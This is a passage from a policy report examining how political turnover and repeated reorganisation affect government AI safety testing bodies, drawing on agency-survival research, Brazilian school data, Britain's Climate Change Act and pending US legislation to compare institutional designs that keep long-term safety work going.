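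Even so, predictions of collapse have been wrong so far. In early 2025 a forum post, *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, said staff feared that NIST was about to cut 497 jobs and leave the institute unable to function. In July 2026 Transformer reported that the institute still had some of Washington's strongest technical talent, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who was its head of AI safety. ABC News mentioned departures that November but didn't give a number.

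### What new mayors did to Brazilian schools

Departures matter only if the work gets worse. The best evidence that it can get worse comes from *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022), a study of what happened to Brazilian pupils when a new party won the mayor's office. Municipalities run most primary schools in Brazil, and mayors have a lot of control over the staff. According to a 2018 draft of the paper, about 60 percent of headmasters in municipal schools were political appointees.

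Akhtari and colleagues compared towns where the ruling party barely lost with towns where it barely won, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. The result of such a close election is partly luck, so the two groups of towns should be alike in other ways. Comparing all towns with and without a new party would mislead, because voters tend to throw out parties that govern badly, so schools in towns with a new party may already have been declining.

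The draft covers the elections of 2008 and 2012. A year after a new party won, the replacement rate was 28 percentage points higher for headmasters and 11 points higher for teachers. Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. A drop of 0.08 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. Akhtari and colleagues compare the drop to about a third of the gain from some of the most successful education reforms, such as smaller classes.

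The study also rules out several other causes. Schools in the same towns but outside the mayor's control saw no rise in staff replacement and no fall in scores, so a local recession or crime wave cannot explain the result. Funding cannot explain it either, since the new governments at first spent a larger share of their budgets on education. Scores fell whether the winning party was on the left or the right, so the damage came from the upheaval rather than the direction of the new policies.

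Only part of the fall came from the new headmasters having less experience and the new teachers less education. Staff in these schools also reported fewer programmes for pupils, less training and less cooperation with each other. A later replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), reproduced the main results with minor differences in computation.

Schools differ from AI testing bodies, and scores after one year don't show how long the harm lasts. The link to staff is the part of the finding most likely to apply to AI bodies. Akhtari and colleagues argue that political change does harm when politicians can also replace the people who do the work, and they cite earlier research in which a change of party in American mayors' offices had no effect on crime. By that reasoning, Britain's institute should have lost little when it moved to the Cabinet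 Office in July 2026, since it kept its chair. The American centre should have lost more, because the White House intervened in who ran it.

### Measurements that no longer join up

One test result is not much help in judging where AI is heading. To see a trend, testers have to give new models the same tests as old ones, or run some models on both the old and new tests so that they can convert one scale to the other. If a new body brings in new tests and nobody does this work in time, testers can't compare the old results with the new ones. Because companies retire old models, it may be impossible to run the missing tests later.

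The American centre has kept at least one series of measurements going. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the centre's record of the cyber abilities of American and Chinese models since early 2025, before the first renaming, although the centre may have tested some of the older models later. The record combines several tests into one scale, on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it about 91 percent of the time if it scored 400 points higher.

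The latest published update came in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. Officials had told CAISI weeks earlier to stop publishing its reviews, so the halt was not total, although ABC News was still reporting in November that publication had stopped. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models took complete control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

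Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain than other models' because the testers had results from only one benchmark. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Losing tests in a reorganisation would also leave too few results to place a new model accurately.

Some subjects have disappeared from the public record. In November 2025, CAISI assessed an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. The assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber skills, although the institutes published it a week after the model's release and called it preliminary. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the centre was also supposed to study Chinese models for censorship and propaganda and, where appropriate, publish the results. Khanna, relying on press reports, wrote that the centre had stopped publishing them. If the centre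 still collects those results privately, a later director could quickly publish the missing ones, but otherwise the gap may be permanent.

Britain's AI Security Institute provides some protection against such gaps. When it published cyber test results for two freely downloadable Chinese models, it compared them with similar tests it had run in 2025, and it planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis. Researchers can still follow that trend whatever the US government does.

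### Trust from companies and foreign partners

Testers need unusual access to models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the American centre models with the safeguards weakened or removed so that it can find out what they can do. Some of those models are not yet on sale. A company will be more willing to hand one over if it expects to deal with the same people next year and doesn't think the results will be used as a political weapon.

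The first renaming did not reduce the number of partners, and three more companies signed up eleven months after it. Later events gave companies better reasons to worry. Also in May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section on the new agreements from its website without explanation, as Transformer reported. On 12 June, the department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The centre seems to have tested one of them days before Anthropic took it offline.

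Those tests apparently had little influence on the decision, but other developers cannot be sure of that. A developer that thinks testing could lead to a ban has a reason to share less. It is not known whether any has done so. OpenAI has asked for more money for the centre, which suggests that at least one partner wants it to do more.

Transformer found that OpenAI's document on its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The upheaval in Washington may not explain this difference, because the British institute has far more money and more than three times the staff. The American centre may also have reported weaknesses that the companies did not credit or that officials wanted to keep secret.

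Foreign partnership has held up better than one would expect from the arguments in Washington. The two institutes have an agreement to share research and testing, and they completed the Kimi K3 assessment together three days after the centre's director resigned. This suggests that working relationships between specialists can survive considerable trouble among their leaders.

### Paying to start again

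Norris and Adam estimate that creating a new British department costs £15 million in the first year, nearly a quarter of what the AI Security Institute received for 2025/26. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because renaming a small unit inside NIST costs far less than creating a department. For AI bodies, the lost time probably matters more than the money.

The US AI Safety Institute needed about nine months from its announcement in November 2023 to sign its first agreements with companies. At the rate METR currently measures, time horizons grow almost sixfold in nine months. If every new plan took nine months to become productive, a body that got a new plan every two years would spend 38 percent of its time getting started. If each plan lasted ten years, the share would fall to under 8 percent. Repeated replacement can therefore use up a large part of a programme's life, even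 if a single replacement is manageable.

Most replacements don't start from nothing, though, and some of the effort produces improvements. When the centre renegotiated its agreements to match the instructions from Lutnick and the AI Action Plan, negotiators presumably had the old texts to work from. NIST says the agreements now support testing in classified settings and leave room to respond quickly as AI advances, both of which would be useful under any president.

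### Rules that people expect to disappear

Constant change also affects people who have not yet lost anything. Russell (2017), in *IfG counts cost of government policy changes*, described how qualifications in Britain kept changing, so that students and employers could not be sure theirs would last. Such employers have little reason to learn what the latest certificate means.

Economists call a closely related problem *time inconsistency*. A policy is time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce today but will not be the best one to carry out later, so people who foresee this don't believe the announcement. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences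 there, but people know it will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build anyway and it ends up paying for dams.

In that example the same government stays in office and its aims never change. An election adds a different reason for doubt, because the next leader may never have agreed with the policy. AI companies have to allow for both.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order stating that it should not be read as authority to require licences. Ten days later his Commerce Department used a 2018 export-control law to require a licence for distributing an Anthropic model. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo to Lutnick, called this an apparently significant new use of the law. The order had not ruled this out, but a company that took the order as a sign that licences would not be required would have planned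 wrongly.

An invented example shows how doubt about a rule affects spending on safety. Suppose that a rule requires a company to build a testing team and a secure laboratory. This costs 10 now and returns 3 a year for as long as the rule lasts, because the company avoids fines and keeps its customers. The first return comes after a year. The company values money a year from now at 95 percent of the same sum today. If the chance of repeal each year is h, then:

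expected returns = 3 × x ÷ (1 − x), where x = 0.95 × (1 − h)

| Yearly chance of repeal | Expected returns | Gain or loss after paying 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 28 | +18 |
| 10 percent | 18 | +8 |
| 19 percent | 10 | 0 |
| 30 percent | 6 | −4 |

The company stops investing when the yearly chance of repeal passes about 19 percent. The government then loses the laboratory, even if the rule stays in force for decades.

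The turning point depends heavily on the initial cost. If the laboratory cost 20, the company would stop at a yearly risk of about 8.5 percent. If complying meant a few forms that cost 2, it would carry on until the risk reached 58 percent. An unreliable rule can therefore produce plenty of paperwork while discouraging the expensive preparation that long-term safety work needs. A researcher deciding whether to spend years learning to test for a danger that has not arrived faces much the same calculation.

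Ordinary political change probably wouldn't have this effect. Agencies in Lewis's data ended at an average rate of 3.8 percent a year, far below 19 percent, though rules and agencies may not last equally long. The risk is higher for a rule that is openly contested. Before the 2024 election, Republicans had promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, and a company planning that summer might reasonably have put the risk of repeal near one half.

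Companies can also learn from delays to put off preparing for new rules. When the European Commission proposed postponing its rules for high-risk AI by up to sixteen months, a company that had prepared early could have spent the money later. In the example, putting off a cost of 10 for sixteen months saves only about 0.7. The effect would be bigger at the next deadline if companies assumed that it would move too and waited to prepare.

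### How much of the work carried on?

By 5 May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is an average of about one every three weeks since November 2023. It did this with very little money and despite a change of president, a change of name and the loss of a director after four days. This suggests that upheaval does not necessarily stop safety work.

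The number comes from the centre's own announcement, which does not list the evaluations or describe how thorough they were. The count also ends before the most disruptive months, when the centre lost another director and most of its public voice. The number still shows that testing can continue under a new name and new political leadership. Two sources told Transformer in July that testing was continuing much as before, which slightly extends the evidence.

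Companies also have their own reasons to test. Suppose 2 of the 3 units of yearly return in the example above came from customers who want safe products, and so would continue after repeal. Those 2 units alone would be worth 38 to the company, so it would build the laboratory whether or not the rule was repealed. This argument works best for dangers that customers can see. A hospital will pay for software that doesn't give wrong doses, but no company's sales depend on showing that its model wouldn't help a terrorist.

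State laws such as California's SB 53 can keep an investment worthwhile when federal rules are unreliable. A federal rule with a 25 percent yearly chance of repeal would bring the company expected returns of about 7, which is less than the laboratory costs. If a state had the same rule with the same risk, one laboratory satisfied both, and the two repeals were independent, the company would earn returns for as long as either rule survived. The expected return would rise to about 11, and the company would build the laboratory. If Congress overrode the state law when it repealed the federal rule, the state law would no longer raise the expected return.

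Other countries' institutes help in a similar way, since American users benefit just as much when British testers find a flaw in an American model. But these institutes depend on the same few companies for access to models. If one of those companies stopped cooperating with governments in general, several institutes would lose access at once.

### Which costs has anyone seen in AI?

The table separates what has happened to AI bodies from what critics have to infer.

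| Cost | Seen in AI | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in coverage | More than sixteen months between the end of the reporting duty and the new access scheme | Dangers went unnoticed in that time |
| Departing experts | Two directors lost in four months, other departures reported | Upheaval drove the other staff away and made testing worse |
| Broken measurements | Some results on Chinese models reportedly no longer published | The underlying data are lost for good |
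| Lost trust | Details of agreements removed from a government website | Companies or foreign partners share less |
| Set-up costs | Nine months before the first American agreements | Later replacements take as long |
| Weaker preparation | No measured case | Companies invest less because they expect repeal |

No study has measured whether replacing AI plans makes accidents more likely. Such a study would be difficult because serious accidents are rare, and a test lost when a plan is replaced leads to one only if the test would have found a real flaw, nobody else finds that flaw, and the company or the government would have been willing to act on the result.

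Officials' and companies' willingness to act on what testers find may matter most. If they mostly ignore those findings, as the president's advisers seem to have done in the struggle over Mythos and Fable that Transformer describes, interrupting the tests adds little risk today. The harm comes later, if a government becomes willing to listen because of a more frightening model and the people, methods and records it needs are gone.

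## Which institutional designs keep long-term safety goals in place?

A government that becomes willing to act on AI dangers will depend on testers, methods and records that earlier governments maintained. Legislators can make these harder to scrap, but each safeguard protects against a particular threat. For instance, a founding statute prevents a president from closing a body unilaterally, but it doesn't prevent Congress from defunding it. These safeguards also restrain careful successors as well as careless ones.

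### Statutes, boards and fixed terms

The best evidence on *insulation*, the features that make a body harder for current leaders to redirect or close, comes from *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004). Lewis studied 423 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, nearly the same set as in his earlier work, and found that agencies with more protection from presidents lasted longer. Agencies exempt from the normal White House review of their budget requests had close to a 60 percent chance of surviving fifty years, against 20 percent for others. Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms had about a 35 percent chance, against about 25 percent for those without fixed terms.

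Lewis's model estimates how each feature changes the logarithm of an agency's lifespan. The coefficient for a founding statute is 0.49, so a statute multiplies the typical lifespan by e^0.49, or about 1.6. The other coefficients convert the same way.

| Feature | Multiplies typical lifespan by |
|---|---|
| Founding statute | 1.6 |
| Exemption from White House budget review | 4.1 |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 1.5 |
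| Limit on how many leaders can come from one party | 3.2 |
| A board or commission in place of a single head | 0.5 |

As the last row shows, a board without other protection lasts about half as long as an agency with one head, perhaps because boards have a reputation for being slow and bad at planning. A board with fixed terms is still below average, at 0.77. It does better than an ordinary agency only if it also has a party-balance rule, which raises the figure to about 2.5. The figures for these combinations are rough, because only 23 agencies had party-balance rules and the estimate for fixed terms is weak.

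Lewis offers two reasons why insulated agencies last. They can be harder to close, and Congress may be less inclined to close them because their policies don't swing with each new president. Fixed terms and party balance do little to make an agency legally harder to close, so their effect on how long agencies last supports the second reason. But Lewis had no measure of the agencies' policies and had to assume that insulation kept them moderate.

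He also measured whether organisations survived, not whether they kept their goals. He cites Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast's study of the National Labor Relations Board, whose members serve fixed terms. They found that presidents needed only about two years, on average, to gain control of the board by choosing new members. An AI testing board could similarly outlast a hostile president but lose interest in the dangers it was set up to study.

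American courts have since made fixed terms less dependable. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) lists *Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about Trump's dismissal of a federal trade commissioner, among decisions that limit the independence of federal agencies. Lewis's data end in 1997, so his figures probably overstate how much a fixed term would protect the head of a new AI body.

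Harry Truman's career shows a drawback of insulating agencies from political control. As a senator in the 1930s, he wanted the independent Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate waterways, arguing that transport "should be no political football". As president, he found that transport policy was incoherent and that he could do little about it, partly because of arrangements he had supported. He then favoured a single transport department under his own control.

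### Funding that a successor cannot easily stop

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had most of the protections in Lewis's table. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to give members independent advice on technology. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and its director served a six-year term. Because it was part of the legislative branch, it did not have to send its budget requests through the White House.

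None of this protected the OTA from Congress. After winning the 1994 elections, Republicans wanted to show that they would cut their own institution's spending, and an office with about 140 permanent staff and a budget of around $22 million was easy to cut. Some critics also thought its reports took too long. Congress gave the OTA only enough money to close, which it did in September 1995. Congress never repealed the OTA's statute, so the office still exists in law, without staff or money.

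The OTA's history is a single case, but it shows a gap in Lewis's statistics. Most of the features he studied protect an agency from presidents, and they work partly because Congress likes the results. An agency that Congress funds each year has no such protection if Congress stops supporting it.

Because the statute survives, Congress could revive the office by funding it, without passing a new founding law. Supporters tried this in 2019 and failed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken on some of the office's work. It began with a few technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger team in 2019.

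Funding a safety body from outside the annual budget may make it harder to close, but its leader can still refuse the money and legislators can still reduce it. James and colleagues found that British executive agencies with their own income had some protection from closure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress doesn't have to approve its budget each year. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

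Guaranteeing funding for AI testing several years at a time would be a reasonable compromise. The spending plans for Britain's AI Security Institute run to 2029/30, so it can hire people and order computing time with some confidence. Longer guarantees would make it harder to move money away from tests that are no longer useful.

### Decisions in the hands of career staff

A new political head can stop a body's work even if the body keeps its statute and budget. Political appointees can guard against this by handing decisions to career officials, whom later appointees cannot easily dismiss. Lawyers call this *subdelegation* because Congress has already delegated the power once.

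The practice is common. *Strategic Subdelegation* (Feinstein and Nou) counts nearly 1,600 transfers of consequential powers from appointees to civil servants published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, from 1979 to 2019. At the Food and Drug Administration, career officials in 33 positions held the power to approve new drugs. The supervisor of Alaska's Tongass National Forest, also a career official, used a delegated power in 2016 to protect old trees from logging.

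Feinstein and Nou studied why appointees give power away. They estimated the political views of agency heads and civil servants from campaign donations and found that appointees delegated more to staff with similar views. Appointees were especially likely to do so in the last months of an administration, when the other party was about to take over. Officials in Trump's first administration made more of these transfers per year than Obama's did in any year, despite Trump's hostility to the civil service.

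This is good evidence that appointees use delegation to bind their successors, but weaker evidence that it works. Feinstein and Nou argue that court rulings and interest groups make delegations hard to reverse. However, they tested hypotheses about when appointees delegate, not how long the delegations last. An appointee can usually delegate a power without public consultation, and a successor might be able to take it back the same way.

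The power most worth delegating at an AI testing centre may be the power to publish its reports. If the Commerce Secretary had formally given that power to a career scientist and announced this in the Federal Register, officials who wanted to stop the centre's reports in June 2026 would have had to overrule a named person or revoke a public document. That would probably not have stopped a determined White House, but it would have made it harder to halt the reports through private instructions.

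Delegation also depends on the laws that protect career staff. In October 2020 Trump signed an order to weaken those protections for officials in policy roles, and he revived the plan in January 2025. Another objection is democratic, since an appointee who hands power to sympathetic staff a month before losing office is trying to keep voters from getting the change they chose. The case for delegation is much stronger for technical judgements, such as whether a test is valid, than for decisions about which risks a country should accept.

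### Supporters outside government

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) is the standard study of what happens to major American reforms after they pass. He argues that reforms last when they break up the groups that opposed them and lead others to invest in the new arrangements.

Airline deregulation is one of his successes. Congress freed airlines in 1978 to choose their own routes and fares, and later abolished the board that had controlled them. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports and new low-cost carriers grew, so within a few years hardly any large company wanted the old system back. By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, which helped the public a little but gave no particular group a strong reason to defend it. Companies and other groups kept asking for special treatment, and Congress gradually put many tax breaks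 back.

Patashnik chose a small number of prominent reforms, so we can't use his cases to estimate how often supporters save a policy. The market in sulphur dioxide permits, which he also counted as a lasting reform, largely collapsed around 2010 after court rulings and new regulations.

Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* models a similar idea formally and also explains how an order without a statute can survive a hostile president. On a line where 0 is current policy and negative numbers are stricter safety rules, the president wants −1, Congress wants +1, and a president acting alone can move policy no further than −0.5. Lobbying shifts what both the president and Congress want by the difference in strength between supporters and opponents. These numbers come from Foster's illustration, which also gives opponents a strength of 2. Suppose supporters have a strength of 2.5.

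Lobbying then moves Congress from 1 to 0.5. This is not enough for Congress to pass a stricter law, so the president acts alone and sets policy at −0.5. A later president, like Congress, wants +1. If the two sides are as strong as before, lobbying again moves both the president and Congress to 0.5, and they undo the policy.

But the policy may have changed how strong the two sides are. Foster uses β for the size of this feedback. Each unit of policy adds β to the supporters' strength and takes β from the opponents', so half a unit changes the difference between them by β. The new outcome is:

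0.5 − β

The policy survives in full if β is at least 1. If β is only 0.2, policy ends at 0.3, which is looser than it was before the first president acted.

Foster's main real-world example is cannabis. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal law against people who followed state laws allowing the drug, and a legal industry grew in those states. Trump's first attorney general withdrew the instructions in January 2018, but two years later prosecutions had not noticeably resumed. By contrast, presidents have dropped or restored the rule barring foreign aid to groups that promote abortion with each change of party since the Reagan years, because the rule doesn't make either side much stronger.

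In Foster's model, supporters who are strong enough to get a law through a reluctant Congress are also strong enough to defend it later, so statutes would outlast orders even if both were equally easy to repeal. This adds to the earlier doubt about how much of the protection in Lewis's data came from the statutes themselves. But the model overstates how durable laws are, because every law in it survives, whereas Congress defunded the OTA even though a statute had created it. Foster also lists the Environmental Protection Agency's environmental justice office as a survivor, but the agency announced in March 2025 that it would close such offices.

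Biden's reporting duty for AI developers had very little feedback of this kind. It applied to a few companies, which reported to officials confidentially, so almost nobody outside government could use the reports or build a business on them. When Trump ended the duty, few people lost anything they could identify.

Outside audits would create more defenders. The Federation's memo, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private AI auditors against minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay fees, and the clearinghouse would assign their auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that safety claims now rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and having the clearinghouse assign auditors would weaken that incentive.

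The clearinghouse would also give auditing firms, their staff and perhaps insurers a reason to defend the system against a later government. This would help the system last, but it is also the main danger, because auditors would want to keep a test that brought in fees even if it had stopped detecting anything dangerous. Another weakness is that companies would join voluntarily, so the most careless developer could stay out.

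### Records, handovers and evidence

Keeping records is cheaper than any of these designs and sacrifices almost no flexibility. It is meant for leaders who drop a plan because they don't know what it did. The Institute for Government describes how easily this happens in Britain. Nicholas Macpherson, who once ran the Treasury, told its panel that ministers under pressure to act create "a Year Zero effect" in which officials start from scratch each time. The civil servants who could correct those ministers have often moved on too. Rachel Wolf, a former adviser to the prime minister, described "panic" among officials at the idea of staying in one post for more than 18 months.

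The Institute recommends that departments use digital records to capture what they know, and that the senior official in charge of policymaking be responsible for institutional memory. It says new proposals should come with evidence about earlier reforms, and parliamentary committees should require a statement of that evidence. It also wants the Treasury to scrutinise the cost of reorganisations more closely, and the civil service to reward people who stay and build expertise.

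On this basis, an AI testing body could be given a handover duty. Before a director left, the body would have to give the successor a list of its tests, the models it had run them on, its agreements with companies and the results it had not yet explained. It would also identify the tests it considered outdated. A new minister could still cancel everything, but would first have received a written account of the consequences.

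New Zealand already has a duty of this type. Its Public Service Act 2020 requires department heads to publish briefings on long-term trends and risks at least once every three years, independently of ministers. Britain has a related rule for spending. If a department's top civil servant thinks a minister's plan is poor value for money, they can ask the minister for a written instruction to proceed, which the government normally publishes.

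There is little evidence that any of this reduces churn. The Institute bases its recommendations on case histories and interviews, and nobody seems to have compared departments that adopted them with departments that did not. Evidence statements can also become a formality, with officials writing down whatever supports a decision the minister has already made. A good archive will not deter a leader who wants credit for something new. But the next leader would still have the records, which makes them good value for what they cost.

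### The Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 is probably the best-known attempt to keep governments working towards a distant goal while letting them change how they pursue it. The House of Commons passed it by 463 votes to 3. Its main parts work together:

- **A long-term target.** The Act originally required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80 percent from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 Parliament raised this to 100 percent, or *net zero*, which means that any remaining emissions must be balanced by removals.
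- **Five-year budgets.** The government sets a legal limit on total emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years before the period starts. A government therefore inherits limits from its predecessors and sets others for its successors.
- **An independent committee.** The Climate Change Committee, a body of outside experts with its own staff, recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress.
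- **A duty to respond.** Ministers must publish an answer to each progress report. If they set a budget at a different level from the one that the committee recommended, they must explain why.

The Act leaves the choice of policies to ministers. A government can tax petrol, subsidise wind farms or pay people to insulate their houses. Its successor can drop all three, but must then find other ways to stay within the same limit. Revising policies is therefore normal and doesn't require starting again.

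By 2024 Britain's emissions were about half their 1990 level, and the country had met its first three carbon budgets, the third by about 15 percent. The Act did not cause all of this fall, and we can't observe what emissions would have been without it. They were already falling before 2008, a recession and the pandemic reduced them further, and power companies had several reasons to stop burning coal.

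Continuity is easier to judge. The target and committee survived several changes of prime minister, two changes of governing party, and the replacement of the department responsible for climate policy in 2016 and again in 2023. Courts helped enforce the Act, and in 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that government plans for meeting the budgets were not good enough. In this report's terms, governments repeatedly changed the people and the instruments but kept the main goal and made it stricter.

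The Act has been less effective at making ministers choose difficult policies. A leader can support a distant target and leave the unpopular measures to someone else. In September 2023, for example, Sunak postponed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 while insisting that he was keeping the 2050 target.

Political support for the Act has also weakened. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election, arguing that its targets made energy more expensive. Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, also wants to abandon net zero. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who had raised the target, called Badenoch's promise a "catastrophic mistake". A British government with a majority can repeal an ordinary law, so the Act has always depended on political agreement. The Act may have slowed the breakdown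 of that agreement, since seventeen years passed before a leader of one of the two main parties promised to repeal it.

### How much of it could AI policy copy?

The Act relies on a quantity that officials can measure and add up. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a car or a steelworks, so a government that misses its limit in one industry can make up for it in another. AI safety has no such unit, so officials cannot subtract better defences against hacking from a higher risk of engineered diseases, and nobody has a reliable measure of either.

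The available measures track an input, such as training compute, or what models can do, such as METR's time horizons, rather than safety. A government could instead set targets for its own work, such as the share of advanced models that its institute tests before release, or the number of days before it publishes an assessment. Those are easy to count, but meeting them doesn't mean anybody is safer. If companies released 20 models in a year and the institute tested 18, it would meet a 90 percent target even if the two it missed were the most dangerous.

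The timetable would not transfer either. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, time horizons would grow about 100,000-fold in five years, so a test plan fixed for five years would be useless well before it ended. Budgets for staff and laboratories could still run for five years, but the tests would need review at least once a year.

The committee and the duty to respond would transfer much better. The International AI Safety Report already gives governments an independent summary of the evidence, but no government has to reply to it. A national law could require ministers to say within, for example, three months which of an expert committee's findings they accepted and what they would do about them. Ministers could still reject the advice, but they could no longer ignore it quietly. Britain's AI Security Institute could supply the committee with evidence, but it could not easily be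 the committee because it is part of the government it would advise.

### Giving the successor something to announce

All these designs make it harder to drop a plan. Rewarding leaders for keeping one may be just as useful. Since leaders get most credit for what they start, a good design would let them publicly add to the plans they inherit.

The Climate Change Act, perhaps by accident, let a later prime minister make a historic announcement without replacing the committee or the budgets. In June 2019, in her last weeks in office, Theresa May changed the Act's target to net zero after a Commons debate of about ninety minutes. The American research plan of 2016 allowed something similar on a smaller scale, since each later administration could add its own priority.

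Legislators could schedule a relaunch, for example by requiring each new government to publish an AI safety strategy, with whatever title and priorities it liked, between six and twelve months after taking office. The delay would give ministers time to learn what they had inherited. Meanwhile, the testing body would keep running a core set of tests, and the government would have to publish its reasons for removing any of them. If preparing a relaunch took the body two months of work every four years, that would be about 4 percent of its time, compared with 19 percent if it spent nine months setting itself up again.

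A name is the least harmful thing for an institution to give up. Changing it can have slightly absurd results, but does less harm than losing a dataset. In late November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre's official page, still listed essentially the same tasks that Lutnick had given the centre in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The page's news section still called the centre "CAISI" in the title of an assessment of a Chinese model.

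Changing names can make it harder to find old results or check who is responsible. Permanent labels for tests and datasets would help, as would a public list of what each relaunch kept and dropped. Without that list, a government could use a relaunch to hide a cut.

### Bills in Congress and California's law

The main U.S. proposal for protecting the testing centre gets several of these choices backwards. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) on 18 June 2026 with three other Republicans and a Democrat. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The bill would require the Commerce Department to maintain the centre within NIST, so a later secretary could not legally abolish it.

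The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have prevented few of the centre's troubles. The Commerce Secretary, acting through a deputy, would choose the director. The text sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal, so the White House could still have removed a director after four days. The director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to, so the halt to public reports would also have been legal.

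By contrast, the bill does fix the name. The body would become the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would let it go back to the initials CAISI. An entry for the law's table of contents still says "Standards" where the main text says "Security", apparently by mistake. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that Trump's order of September 2026 left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, so Congress would be writing "AI" into law while agencies were removing it elsewhere. A better bill would let the secretary choose the name, but would fix the director's term and include a duty to publish, with an exception for dangerous details.

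The more useful parts of the text would give the centre a right to take part in White House discussions of AI policy, let it send its findings directly to the National Security Council, and require the secretary to give Congress the centre's budget, goals and measures of success each year. A later government could not easily remove the record this creates. But the centre would have no power to regulate, so it would not get the extra protection that regulators seem to have in both Lewis's data and Greasley and Hanretty's.

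Funding would remain uncertain. The bill authorises $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to vote the funds each year. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the figure insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment until lawmakers had a better idea of the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts.

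The founding provision would expire five years after becoming law. This guards against keeping a useless body for ever, and it would give a later Congress a chance to relaunch the centre. But opponents could also close the centre by doing nothing, which is much easier than passing a repeal.

State law offers a different kind of protection because a president cannot revoke it. Besides requiring developers to publish and report safety information, California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Federal officials also cannot withdraw the safety frameworks that developers publish under the law. The law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to say how well companies follow it or whether it will last.

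Its greatest weakness is that Congress can override it. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a wider draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would put the testing centre into law and add federal safety rules for the most advanced models. It would also override many state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

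One national standard would be simpler for companies, and a well-funded federal centre might protect people better than differing state laws. But if Congress overrode those laws and then let the centre's funding lapse, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), people would have neither protection. A safer bill would suspend state laws only while the centre was funded and doing its job.

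None of these bills is likely to be the final version. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will then take over the majority. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has already published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. H.R. 9363 is a good starting point because the vote for it was unanimous, and a law that both parties helped write is less likely to be seen as the other party's project in 2029.

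### Comparing the designs

Any of these protections can preserve a mistake. Suppose Congress had written Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations into law in 2023 without letting officials change it. The reporting duty might well have survived Trump's return, but by 2026 it would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year. A law that fixed the duty to report but let officials revise the number would have protected the duty without locking in an outdated threshold. It generally makes sense to protect the ability to find out about dangers more strongly than any particular theory of where they will come from.

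| Design | Problem it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | A leader closes the body by order | Moderate: hundreds of US agencies, but strong supporters may explain part of the effect | Locks in outdated definitions or thresholds |
| Board with fixed terms and party balance | A new leader replaces everyone at once | Moderate for survival, weak for keeping goals | Slow decisions, and a bad plan that voters cannot easily change |
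| Funding for several years or from fees | Budget cuts end the work | Limited: some British data and individual cases | Money keeps flowing to useless tests, or a hostile head refuses to spend it |
| Delegation to career staff | Appointees block technical work | Good on why appointees do it, weak on whether it lasts | Outgoing officials entrench their own views |
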